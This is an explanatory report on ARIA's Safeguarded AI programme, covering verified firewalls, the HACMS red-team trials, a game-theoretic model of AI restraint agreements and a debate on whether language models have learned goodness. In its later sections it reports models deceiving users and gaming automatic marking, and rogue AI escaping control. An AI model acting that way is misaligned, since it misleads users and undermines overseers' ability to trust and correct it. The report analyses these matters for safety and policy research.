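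Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall, a device or program that decides which messages may enter a network. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent commands over dedicated wires, but many of these connections now run over the internet. He wanted the firewall to protect this kind of connection between two known points.

Suppose a control room sends commands to an electricity substation. A specification for the substation's firewall might require that, for every possible sequence of incoming messages and every message m in it,

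forwarded(m) ⇒ authentic(m) and permitted(m) and fresh(m).

The arrow means "only if". A message is authentic if its sender holds the control room's secret key, permitted if it is a command that the substation accepts, and fresh if it isn't a copy of an earlier message. Without the freshness condition, an attacker could record a genuine command to disconnect a power line and resend it later.

A firewall that blocks everything would pass, like the controller that disconnects every customer, so the operator must also require that every message meeting all three conditions eventually gets through. The firewall's code must also be free of memory errors, because an attacker might otherwise send a message labelled as longer than it is and make the program reveal or overwrite other data.

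Firewalls are attractive because one of them can protect many other programs. Suppose a site has 20 programs that an attacker can reach, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent.

Proving ten of the 20 programs secure would only reduce this to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent. A verified firewall in front of all 20 would stop an outsider without the key from reaching any of them. The operator could also keep its old equipment, which matters in an industry that can't easily replace or stop it.

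ARIA broadened the idea in its 2026 call, suggesting several components that could fit in front of existing systems. One was a verified server for SSH, a common method of logging in to remote computers. Another was a program to decide which devices may connect to each other through WireGuard, a widely used protocol for encrypted connections. The proof would not cover the encryption itself, so the team would have to rely on other people's work for it.

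### The precedent: HACMS

Dalrymple and Ammann both based their confidence on HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme DARPA ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes the programme's attempts to make drones, helicopters and other vehicles resistant to hacking.

DARPA first gave a "red team" of professional testers six weeks with the unmodified vehicles. The testers found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. While a small quadcopter drone was in flight, they could crash its operator's computer and fly the drone themselves. They had all the documents and source code, but DARPA excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware worked correctly.

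The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved that the software was free of memory errors and would discard any message that was malformed or didn't come from an authorised sender. They also proved that any valid message reaching the drone would eventually affect its motors. An operator would want very similar properties from the substation's firewall. The red team had another six weeks and full access to the code, but could not break in.

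The next test is more relevant to power grids, because few operators can replace all their software. The researchers added a second computer to the drone and ran seL4 on it. seL4 is a formally verified microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can access. It divided the computer's memory into two parts, one for the security-critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera program. Boeing engineers set up a full-size helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird, in a similar way.

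This time, the red team started with complete control of the Linux part. It still couldn't get into the protected part or otherwise disrupt either vehicle. In one test, it attacked from inside the quadcopter's computer during a flight and destroyed the camera program, but the drone kept flying normally. A safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled with the new software.

In v2.0, Ammann writes that verified components withstood prolonged attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is accurate, although the vehicle attacked during a flight test was the small drone, and the HACMS researchers never verified all of the helicopter's software. HACMS showed that a verified core can protect a vehicle from the rest of its software, which is more useful for old infrastructure than a wholly verified machine would be.

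The account also comes from people who had a stake in the programme. Fisher had led HACMS, and Launchbury and Richards worked at DARPA. The testers' initial break-ins show that they could find flaws, which makes their later failures more convincing. But they didn't have the AI tools that attackers have now. The proofs cover attacks of any sophistication as long as their assumptions hold, so better AI would mainly help attackers look for where the assumptions fail.

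### Kathleen Fisher's appointment

Fisher became ARIA's chief executive around the time of the change. In the interview of 28 November 2025, Dalrymple mentioned her work on HACMS and called her "our incoming CEO". She had taken up the post by early 2026, when ARIA announced that Ammann would succeed Dalrymple.

Nothing ARIA has published shows that Fisher asked for the move to cybersecurity. Her predecessor had approved the cancellation of the machine-learning award, and Dalrymple proposed the firewall publicly before she took over. She could still have steered the programme towards her own speciality, since Dalrymple already knew she was coming when he proposed the firewall and would have expected her to understand the idea.

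Her appointment probably made the new direction easier to support inside ARIA, but the change can be explained without it. HACMS was already an obvious precedent for anyone interested in verified security, and AI-assisted attacks were a good reason to return to it.

### What a proof leaves out

HACMS assumed correct hardware, but a processor can have faults or leak secrets through small differences in timing. ARIA hopes teams will eventually extend proofs from source code down to the hardware, but engineers often lack a precise mathematical description of how a processor behaves.

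CompCert, a verified compiler, shows both the danger and the value of proofs. A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions for a processor. The computer scientist John Regehr tested several C compilers with automatically generated programs and, by 2011, had found 325 bugs. A few were in CompCert, in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Regehr found bugs in the middle part of every other compiler he tested, but he found no such bugs in CompCert's middle part, which is verified, even after about six years of processor time.

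The weak point can therefore be the unverified code around a proof or the specification itself. Ammann mentions a recent project in which general-purpose AI helped translate zlib, a widely used file-compression library, into Lean. The team proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it always returns the original. This property is important, but it doesn't cover what happens when an attacker sends a file that the compressor could never have produced. A security team would have to specify that case separately.

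ARIA's definition of pure cyber excludes social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. A verified firewall would still accept commands from an attacker who had stolen the control room's key. HACMS's guarantee about valid messages covered only those that reached the drone, so an enemy could still jam the radio signal.

The labour required is another limit. The seL4 developers wrote about 10,000 lines of code and 480,000 lines of proof. Fisher and colleagues put the work at 13 person-years for the kernel and its proof, plus nine for improving the tools. ARIA's figure is higher, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the parts on which security depends, and writing the code and the proof together because proving things about an existing program is harder.

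ARIA expects its cybersecurity teams to have two to four people for up to 15 months. Four people would provide five person-years of work. At the lower figure for seL4, without counting its tools, they would complete about

5 / 13 × 10,000 ≈ 3,800 lines.

This would be enough for a small firewall but not for a browser or an operating system. The move to cybersecurity depends on AI's ability to write proofs, which has improved a great deal, and on whether people can write good specifications for larger systems.

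### The 2026 cybersecurity call

ARIA opened the new call on 20 May 2026, with a first deadline of 1 July. It offered three to six "blue teams" £2.5 to £3.5 million each to build and verify security software. A separate red team would receive £2 to £3 million to attack that software. ARIA required every blue team to make AI central to its work and to publish its specifications and proofs, so that outsiders could check what the team had proved.

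In each eight-week cycle, the blue teams build and verify for six weeks, the red team attacks for one, and the blue teams spend the last week studying its report and choosing their next target. ARIA estimated that each team would spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing. That is up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, perhaps half of a typical grant, which suggests that ARIA expects AI to do much of the work.

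ARIA's programme page now lists eight projects sharing £22 million, more projects and slightly more money than planned in the call. Their aims include containing AI agents and protecting code on millions of Android devices. ARIA doesn't mention a firewall in this short description, so Dalrymple's proposed demonstration may not be among the first targets.

The £22 million is more than twice the budget of the cancelled second phase. ARIA had already moved the £18 million from the machine-learning award to the tooling area, and it hasn't explained where the additional money came from.

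The red team's workload could weaken the results. ARIA planned for it to handle three to five blue teams at once, with one week of attacks per cycle, whereas the HACMS testers had six weeks for each round. ARIA's testers can study the systems while the blue teams build them, and AI will help them work faster. Even so, surviving a week's attack by a team with several other targets would be weaker evidence than HACMS produced. The first cycle was due to end in late October, but by late November ARIA had published no results on its programme page.

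ARIA is still looking for more blue teams. Its follow-on call opened on 4 September, with a first cut-off on 31 October and decisions due on 30 November. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised the same £2.5 to £3.5 million per team. Teams that join after the November decisions will have a year or less before the programme ends.

Power grids and supply chains remain on Ammann's list of later applications, and she has raised the possibility of another applications call in 2027. But a team funded then would have only months for work that ARIA originally expected to take about two years.

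## Why did the goal change from an agreed way of using AI to societal resilience?

Dalrymple's original plan depended on rival companies and governments agreeing to use their most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in v2.0 that timely international consensus on this had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. That doesn't require an agreement. For example, a verified firewall protects its owner whatever other countries do.

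Ammann did not explain in v2.0 why consensus had become less likely. Dalrymple gave his own reasons in a podcast interview in mid-2026. The game-theoretic argument he published in 2024 shows how easily the agreement could have failed.

### From guarantees to an agreement

In v1.1, Dalrymple described an "aspirational theory of change". The first step was to persuade scientists that AI with guarantees could be useful. People would then use some of that AI's work to defend humanity against rogue AI, meaning AI that has escaped human control. Once the defences were strong enough, people could safely release the full potential of superhuman AI.

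The restraint would therefore be temporary. Dalrymple argued that rivals could rationally agree to it if they believed that the defences would take less than 15 years and that restrained AI would meanwhile earn more than 5 per cent of what unconstrained AI could.

Dalrymple wanted the toolkit to be open source partly so that countries could check the proof certificates of each other's AI systems and confirm that everyone was following internationally agreed rules.

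ARIA itself planned more modest international work, including joint workshops, research visits and information sharing, particularly with countries exempt from ATAS, the UK's security clearance scheme for foreign researchers. China is not exempt. The programme could supply arguments and tools for an agreement with China, but governments would have to negotiate it.

### The game behind the plan

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) gives the full calculation in Appendix B. Two players, such as two countries, each choose between safe AI, which comes with guarantees, and mainstream AI, which doesn't. A player who wins the race with mainstream AI gets a payoff of 1 if there is no accident. An accident gives both players 0, whoever caused it.

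The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- Mainstream AI causes an accident 50 per cent of the time, and safe AI 0.6 per cent of the time.
- A player with safe AI beats a player with mainstream AI only 5 per cent of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.
- A player who loses to mainstream AI keeps 10 per cent of the value, if there is no accident. A player who loses to safe AI keeps 99 per cent, because the winner is expected to share the benefits.

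Safe AI also costs its users something, because they earn less until the defences are ready. Let T be the number of years this takes and α₀ the fraction of mainstream AI's value that safe AI earns in the meantime. Over the long run, safe AI then keeps a fraction

α = α₀(1 − γ^T) + γ^T

of mainstream AI's value. Here γ is 1/1.0533, which makes income a year from now worth about 5 per cent less than income today. ARIA took this rate from US interest rates at the time.

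For the outcome it labelled "reality after a successful programme", ARIA used T = 10 and α₀ = 16.9 per cent. About 40 per cent of the total value falls in the first ten years, so

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66.

The payoffs follow from this figure:

- If both players choose safe AI, each expects 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.66 ≈ 0.66. The 0.995 is the average of the winner's full share and the loser's 99 per cent.
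- If one player breaks the agreement while the other keeps it, the one who breaks it usually wins but has an accident half the time. It expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 1, plus about 0.03 for the occasions when it loses, or 0.51.
- The player who kept the agreement expects 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1, plus about 0.03 for the occasions when it wins, or 0.08.
- If both choose mainstream AI, each expects 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28.

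The table shows one player's payoff for each combination:

| | Other player chooses safe AI | Other player chooses mainstream AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Chooses safe AI** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **Chooses mainstream AI** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The game has two Nash equilibria, which are outcomes where neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. If both choose safe AI, a player who switches gets 0.51 instead of 0.66, and if both choose mainstream AI, a player who switches gets 0.08 instead of 0.28. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone.

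When α falls below about 0.51, the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both players would prefer an agreement, but each gains by breaking it even when the other keeps it. Below about 0.28, the game becomes what ARIA calls *deadlock*, in which both players would rather both race than both hold back.

ARIA published payoffs only for the last row of the next table, but the same formulas give the others:

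| Case | Years (T) | Value meanwhile (α₀) | α | Payoff if both choose safe AI | Payoff from breaking the agreement | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived before the programme | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.49 | Deadlock |
| Limits stated in v1.1 | 15 | 5% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Perceived after success | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 | Stag hunt |

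The chart in v1.1 puts the last case at 20 per cent, which raises α only to 0.68. An accessible edition describes the chart in words, but as if the limits on years and on value both had to hold. That would put the case "perceived after success" outside the stag hunt, which contradicts the appendix.

### A fragile agreement

In this game, the length of the wait matters much more than the money restrained AI earns during it. If the programme had doubled the perceived value from 3 to 6 per cent but left the wait at 30 years, the players would have stayed in deadlock, whereas cutting the wait to 13 years would have moved them to the stag hunt even with the value still at 3 per cent. With a 13-year wait, the agreement would be barely rational if restrained AI earned nothing in that time. With a 30-year wait, restrained AI would have to earn about 37 per cent of mainstream AI's value for the agreement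 to be rational.

Dalrymple's stated limits were slightly too loose. At 15 years and 5 per cent, breaking the agreement is slightly better than keeping it. At 6 per cent, the wait must be shorter than about 14.4 years for keeping it to be the better choice.

Each player must also trust the other. Suppose a player believes that the other will keep the agreement with probability p. With ARIA's published payoffs, choosing safe AI is better only if

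0.66p + 0.08(1 − p) > 0.51p + 0.28(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 57 per cent. In the 13-year case it must be above about 87 per cent. Agreement can therefore be rational in principle and still fail because neither government is confident enough in the other.

The assumption that a winner with safe AI would share nearly everything is also weak. Even in the 10-year case, the agreement fails unless the loser keeps about half the value. ARIA justified its 99 per cent figure by saying that its kind of safe AI would be "multilateralist", but proving that a system is safe doesn't oblige its owner to share the profits.

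The 50 per cent risk of an accident was also an assumption rather than an estimate. ARIA called it "minimally confident", a neutral starting point for someone who doesn't know the risk. The appendix therefore shows that an agreement could be rational under some plausible assumptions, not that one was likely, and Dalrymple claimed no more than that for it.

### How faster AI could undo the agreement

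In the game, mainstream AI pays off at a steady rate from the first year. If the large profits instead begin only when very powerful AI arrives, holding back before then would cost little. The important delay would be the time from that AI's arrival until the defences are complete.

If powerful AI is ten years away and the defences will take 20 years, the players have to hold back for ten years. With safe AI earning 6 per cent in the meantime, α is 0.62 and the agreement is rational. If powerful AI is only two years away, they have to hold back for 18 years, α falls to 0.43, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The agreement then no longer works, even though the research takes just as long and both governments are just as trustworthy.

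Faster AI progress could also speed up the research, because Dalrymple planned to use AI to help write the models and find the proofs. It hurts the agreement's chances only if it brings powerful AI forward by more time than it saves on the research. Dalrymple later thought the plan was too late for its original purpose, which implies that this had happened.

Impatience could have the same effect. In the 13-year case, the agreement fails if the discount rate rises from 5.33 to 6 per cent, and investors who expect AI to make them rich soon might well demand a higher return for waiting. ARIA also tested a 1 per cent rate, which represents much more patient players. At that rate, players earning 6 per cent while they wait could rationally hold back for about 75 years. A government that cares about its citizens' grandchildren could therefore choose to hold back when a company with impatient shareholders,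 given the same facts, would not.

### The goals of v1.1 and v2.0

| | v1.1 (2024) | v2.0 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal** | Scientific consensus that AI with quantitative guarantees is a workable path | Verification that keeps pace with AI, so that society becomes more resilient |
| **Demonstration** | AI that improves existing operations in at least one narrow field, worth billions of pounds if fully deployed | Verified systems in important fields, starting with cybersecurity |
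| **Route to impact** | Consensus leads rivals to accept restraint while they build defences | People use the verified systems, others build on the open-source toolkit, and experts see what is possible |
| **International agreement** | Necessary for the main theory of change | Not required |

Resilience was already an aim in v1.1, where Dalrymple wrote that managing physical systems with guaranteed AI would build up "large-scale civilisational resilience" against rogue AI. The agreement was supposed to give people time to do this. Ammann still aims to build these defences but no longer expects anyone to wait until they are ready.

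She also kept the demand for quantitative guarantees, including limits on the probability of harm. For physical systems, she wants proofs about how the main controller, its monitor and its backup behave together.

Persuasion is still part of the plan, but in a weaker form. Ammann hopes that working examples will change what experts in safety, engineering and regulation believe is achievable, and therefore what they attempt. Dalrymple had wanted changed beliefs to lead to one particular agreement. Ammann's approach can succeed gradually, for example when an insurer starts to ask for proofs, but it is harder to tell whether it has failed.

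The two goals partly conflict, because resilience makes an agreement less necessary but also reduces the expected loss from racing. In ARIA's game, an accident destroys all the value, so the players have a strong reason to avoid one. Suppose that better defences would save a third of the value after an accident. With the other assumptions of the 10-year case unchanged, a player who breaks the agreement would expect a payoff of about 0.67, slightly more than the 0.66 from keeping it. This is a reason to build defences if an agreement already looks unlikely, but to be cautious about them if one still seems possible.

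### Dalrymple's reasons and their dates

In v2.0, Ammann links both changes of direction to the ARIA interview of 28 November 2025. But in that interview, Dalrymple gave only the pace of AI as the reason for the pivot and did not mention international consensus or China. In its introduction, ARIA even said that its conviction in the programme's vision was "unchanged".

Dalrymple was much more explicit in mid-2026, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work from 2022 until 2025 had assumed that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would adopt his method or an equivalent. He still thought the technology could work, but he no longer thought such adoption was politically feasible.

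One reason was a Chinese project to make advanced chips without foreign equipment. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to etch tiny circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines, but export restrictions stop China from buying them. Dalrymple said Reuters had reported a Chinese "Manhattan Project" to overcome this obstacle, and that this "completely ruins game theory".

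Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) covered the Reuters investigation on 17 December 2025. That was 19 days after ARIA published its interview and probably more than two months after it cancelled the machine-learning award. The Reuters report therefore can't have caused the 2025 pivot, but it could have influenced the decisions in early 2026 and the new goal in v2.0.

Jacobs writes in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine* that, according to Reuters' sources, engineers in Shenzhen finished a prototype in early 2025. It could generate the right kind of light but had not yet produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

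Progress since then looks slow. The prototype had still made no chips in August 2026, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026). In October, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) still described China as far behind.

Dalrymple said, however, that China's effort to make its own advanced chips ruins the agreement whether or not it works, because Chinese leaders have good enough reason to believe it will. He did not explain the mechanism in detail, but a possible one follows from the game, in which restraint would have to last for 10 to 13 years. Even if China doesn't make the chips until 2030, it would have them for more than half of that time, and foreign governments could no longer limit its computing power by controlling the equipment. Dalrymple also pointed out that a country can hide a data centre under a mountain, whereas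 a nuclear test leaves traces that others can detect. Domestic chips and hidden data centres both make it harder for either side to reach the level of trust that the agreement requires.

His other reason was that governments and companies see less danger in AI than he once expected. He said coordination would be very easy if everyone believed the risk of catastrophe was 50 per cent or more, but he thought perceived risk had been falling since about 2024. In the game, agreement also depends on perceived risk. In the 10-year case, the agreement stops being rational if players put the risk of an accident from mainstream AI below about 34 per cent. In the 13-year case, the threshold is about 47 per cent, just under ARIA's neutral starting point.

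He went further and said that some players would prefer a race to everyone slowing down. This would be deadlock, which the game supports much less. In the 10-year case, both players would prefer joint restraint even if the risk of an accident were close to zero, because each would then expect at most 0.55 from a race and 0.66 from restraint. In the 13-year case, they would prefer a race only if the risk were below about 3 per cent. On ARIA's own assumptions, most players who reject an agreement would be in a prisoner's dilemma, so they would still want one if someone could enforce it.

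Dalrymple allowed that a serious warning could change people's minds, provided it involved something other than people misusing AI. He thought this unlikely.

### Is agreement still possible?

Dalrymple said that cooperation between the US and China was far more feasible than most Americans expect, and that only a deal to slow the most advanced AI had become unworkable. He thought the two countries could still agree to limit misuse. They would stop publishing the weights of their most capable models and offer the models only behind safeguards that block dangerous requests. Elsewhere in the interview, he suggested restricting such models to vetted organisations.

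This deal would be easier to reach because both countries could keep competing to develop AI for their economies and armed forces while making it harder for criminals to use. The deal would also reduce the threat that helped push ARIA towards cybersecurity, but it wouldn't require either country to use its own most powerful systems behind a gatekeeper.

Events in September 2026 gave more encouragement to people who still hoped for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that development needed to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators.

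These statements are evidence against deadlock, since leaders who preferred a race would have no reason to ask for coordination. Embedded evaluators could also give each company better grounds for believing that the other was keeping its promises. But the commitment to inspection doesn't limit how fast either company may go. Both companies are also American, so this evidence doesn't show whether Chinese developers would hold back.

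The US and Chinese governments moved closer on AI in the same month. On 25 September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of what President Trump calls "super intelligence", and China confirmed it the next day, calling it an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which include a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) both report that the two sides were to hold their next exchange by November.

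According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the US and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in control of the technology. He also wanted each country to be able to warn the other quickly about serious incidents.

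Ammann published v2.0 four months before the dialogue began, so she could not have taken it into account. The dialogue makes her pessimism seem somewhat less justified, because regular talks about testing could one day lead to common standards, and a toolkit for checking each other's proofs would then be useful. But she had written only that *timely* consensus was less likely, and the programme ends in December 2027. The governments' published statements commit neither side to slowing down or adopting a shared method for using powerful AI, so for now the dialogue offers much less than the original plan required.

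## Did new views on aligning language models drive the changes?

During 2025 Dalrymple also changed his mind about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to behave well of their own accord. He had designed the gatekeeper for AI that nobody could trust, but by January 2026 he believed that the best language models had largely learned what it means to be good. If he was right, the programme had lost part of its original purpose, and his new view might explain the changes better than the official reasons do. The evidence suggests that his change of mind had little to do with the decision to cancel the machine-learning award but did affect what he wanted from the toolkit afterwards.

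### From optimism to doubt and back

Dalrymple said on The Cognitive Revolution in mid-2026 that his first view came from a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, which he read in 1999 at age eight. It left him thinking that extremely intelligent machines would also be extremely wise. In about 2012 he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, that the risk didn't worry him.

Two Go-playing systems from DeepMind changed Dalrymple's mind. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and became even stronger. Dalrymple concluded that a machine could become superb at strategy without picking up any human values. He then spent some years on moral philosophy, partly as a researcher at Oxford, but couldn't find a way to turn wisdom into something a computer could be trained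 on. So he went back to formal methods and containment, and that work led to the ARIA programme.

He asked each new language model philosophical questions, and saw no sign of wisdom in those from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both released in the spring of 2025, were the first to impress him.

He made the claim publicly in January 2026, in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written debate with Gabriel Alfour, whose projects promote a slowdown in AI. Dalrymple said that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models had grasped what it is to be good and were no longer just imitating human values. He still thought a model could in principle be strategically capable without being moral. But he said that in practice the most efficient way to make a model capable was to teach it nearly all human concepts, and that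 this made alignment "much much easier than I had thought".

His estimates of the danger fell accordingly. He recalled on the podcast that in 2022 he had put the chance of catastrophe at 70-something per cent. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent, even if nobody makes further progress on alignment. By mid-2026 his figure was less than 5 per cent. These estimates may not all cover exactly the same risk, but the fall is far too large for that to explain it.

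On the podcast he divided the remaining 5 per cent into five roughly equal parts. Only one was the possibility that he is wrong about AI becoming wise. The others were an engineered pandemic, a military first strike, a war between two powerful groups of AI systems, and competition for land in which solar farms displace food production. He gave a separate 20 to 30 per cent to a future with power concentrated in a few hands, which he regards as dystopian but not catastrophic.

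### Why he thinks alignment has become easier

Dalrymple's explanation begins with pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of human writing. The model absorbs moral concepts before anyone gives it a goal. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, was trained to pursue a goal from the beginning, without any human writing. Dalrymple still thinks this kind of training can produce a cold, amoral optimiser, so his optimism applies only to systems that start from human culture.

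In the next step, models help to produce their own training data. A model writes examples, developers use the better ones to train its successor, and the successor writes better examples. *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism*, a second dialogue between Vals and Dalrymple that month, discusses this process, which Dalrymple dated to 2024. He sees it as a kind of reflection, in which a model gradually replaces muddled ideas with more coherent ones. He expects it to lead towards a "natural abstraction" of goodness, a concept that different minds would reach independently because it describes something real. On the podcast, he compared this to the quadratic equation, which ancient Babylonian and Chinese mathematicians both knew.

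He also relies on research into "emergent misalignment". Researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it began to behave badly in unrelated ways, such as praising Hitler when asked about politicians. Dalrymple infers that models represent good and evil as opposite ends of one scale, so training a model in one virtue should improve it in others. The experiment supports a connection between different kinds of bad behaviour, but it doesn't show that good behaviour spreads just as easily.

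Dalrymple describes current models as being in the right "basin of attraction", like a ball on the slope of a bowl, which will roll to the bottom if nobody interferes. A toy model shows what this requires. Let v measure a model's character, from −1 for thoroughly bad to 1 for thoroughly good, and suppose that each round of self-refinement changes it according to

v(next) = v + 0.5·v·(1 − v²) − c,

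where c is the harm done by other training, such as rewarding the model for passing tests by any means. If c is zero, a model that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.15, then 0.22, and eventually gets close to 1. If c is 0.1, the same model falls to 0.05, then below zero, and ends up near −1. It would have had to start above about 0.21 to improve. Even a model that starts at 0.3 would settle at about 0.88.

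The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure v. But the example shows that a slightly good starting point is enough only if the pull towards goodness is stronger than any pull the other way, and Dalrymple acknowledges that there is such a pull. He called o3 a pathological liar and blamed too much reinforcement learning based on automatic marking. Claude Opus 4.5, his best example of a good model, had more training in which an AI judges answers against written principles. This comparison is weak evidence, because the two models came from different companies and differed in many other ways. He also thought that two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were steps in the wrong direction, and that Fable 5 then returned to the right one.

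He expects the market to correct such mistakes, since customers don't want a product that lies to them. But customers can only reject misbehaviour they notice. He answers that good and bad traits are so entangled that a badly misaligned model would show it, as o3 did. This argument therefore also depends on the single scale of good and evil.

### A warning in the same month

Dalrymple sounded much gloomier in *The Guardian* on 5 January 2026 (Milmo, 2026, *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI*). He warned that there might be too little time to "get ahead of it from a safety perspective" (quoted in Briefly, *World may not have time' to prepare for AI safety risks*). He said people should be concerned about systems that do everything humans do, but better. Humans would be "outcompeted in all of the domains that we need to be dominant in" to keep control of their civilisation,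 he said (also quoted in Jamaica Gleaner, 2026, *Expert warns about the safety risks posed by AI*).

Most of this is compatible with his optimism. He was warning about how fast AI is becoming more capable, but was optimistic about the goals capable AI will have. He could also think that AI will probably be safe and still object that nobody has had time to check, since he told Vals that a risk of 5 to 8 per cent was unacceptable and deserved more work.

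He also didn't believe that slowing down would now make people safer. He argued that freely available models were already close to being dangerous in cyberattacks and biology, so stopping there would leave people without better AI to defend them. He thought it would have been wiser to pause in 2023. "It's too late now, the only way out is through," he told Alfour. On the podcast he said that a better-coordinated humanity should pause for about 12 years, which might reduce the risk from 5 to 2 per cent. The two statements are consistent if the second assumes that everyone would actually stop.

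The remark about control is harder to reconcile with what Dalrymple said elsewhere. In the dialogue with Vals, he said he did not want recognisably human beings to keep control of the far future. On the podcast, he called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable and not necessarily bad. Readers of *The Guardian* would naturally have taken the loss of control as the disaster he was warning about. He may have meant that losing control quickly to badly prepared systems would be bad but handing it over gradually to wise ones would be fine, though he didn't draw that distinction in the published remarks.

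### Alfour's objections

Alfour denied that anyone, human or machine, has discovered what goodness is. He argued that people reason fairly well about situations close to their daily lives and badly about everything else. If morality were like calculus, there would be an agreed definition, and whole classes of moral problems would have known solutions. But people still can't agree on abortion, prisons or even how to run a good election.

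Dalrymple replied that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral. Physicists disagree about how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, yet hardly anyone concludes that there are no laws of physics. He predicted that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas would dissolve by 2032. This bold prediction will be hard to judge, because people who disagree about a dilemma will probably also disagree about whether someone has resolved it.

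They were closer on how current models behave. Alfour said that models regularly tried to deceive him, in conversation and when writing code, and that their moral answers changed with the wording of the question. Dalrymple conceded that models in 2026 still often try to deceive their users. He compared them to a student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in the exam. Such a student makes different mistakes from one who understands nothing, and improves more with practice. He blamed much of the deception on training for coding tasks, and on the hidden instructions that companies give their models, whose tone can be hostile.

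With Vals he put this more precisely. A model that has learned a concept may not act on it by default, or may stop doing so when someone tries to corrupt the model. The only claim he made with any confidence about current models was that they have learned the concept. This makes his position easier to defend, but less useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a model with a power station, which he agreed nobody should yet do without formal verification.

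Alfour's most serious objection was to the source of Dalrymple's evidence. Dalrymple said that question-and-answer tests could not detect whether a model had grasped goodness, and that Anthropic's published misalignment score was not a reliable guide. He said that people with more than a thousand hours of experience, himself included, could form a good impression of a new model in about two hours of conversation. Alfour replied that anyone who spends that long with a system that adapts to them will start to share its vocabulary and tastes, and will find its answers increasingly convincing. He gave the example of a user who objects to each deception until they stop seeing any. The model may have become honest, or it may have become better at deceiving that user.

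Dalrymple accepted much of this. He said he would have stayed away from language models if protecting his own judgement had been his only aim, and that some people should avoid them altogether as a safeguard. He still noticed subtle deceptions every day. On The Cognitive Revolution, he added that his evidence was a kind of personal experience he could not pass on, and that listeners should not adopt his view just because he was so convinced.

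That is good advice, because outsiders can't tell whether Dalrymple's long experience showed him something real or had the effect Alfour described. It would help to have other people judge models' decisions without knowing which model made them, and Dalrymple himself has called for randomised trials of AI agents in realistic settings.

### Other researchers' doubts

Adrià Garriga-Alonso also became more hopeful. Transformer reported that he had left his job in AI safety in December because he thought current methods would be enough. Like Dalrymple, he emphasised that pretraining gives models an understanding of human values. He also said that AI has advanced in small steps, so developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from it.

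But several researchers who accepted there had been progress thought the difficult part was still to come. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not yet superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made similar points. People can catch a model's mistakes while they understand its work, but may lose that ability when it becomes much more capable than they are. Dalrymple's conversations can't settle this question either, since he was talking to models whose reasoning he could mostly follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going very badly at 25 per cent, several times Dalrymple's figure.

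A commenter on the dialogue with Alfour was willing to believe that models understood goodness better than before, but pointed out that a model may know what is good and not care. The commenter also worried about settings where many AI systems interact, such as a company's shipping agent dealing with a scammer's agent, because well-meaning systems can produce a bad result together.

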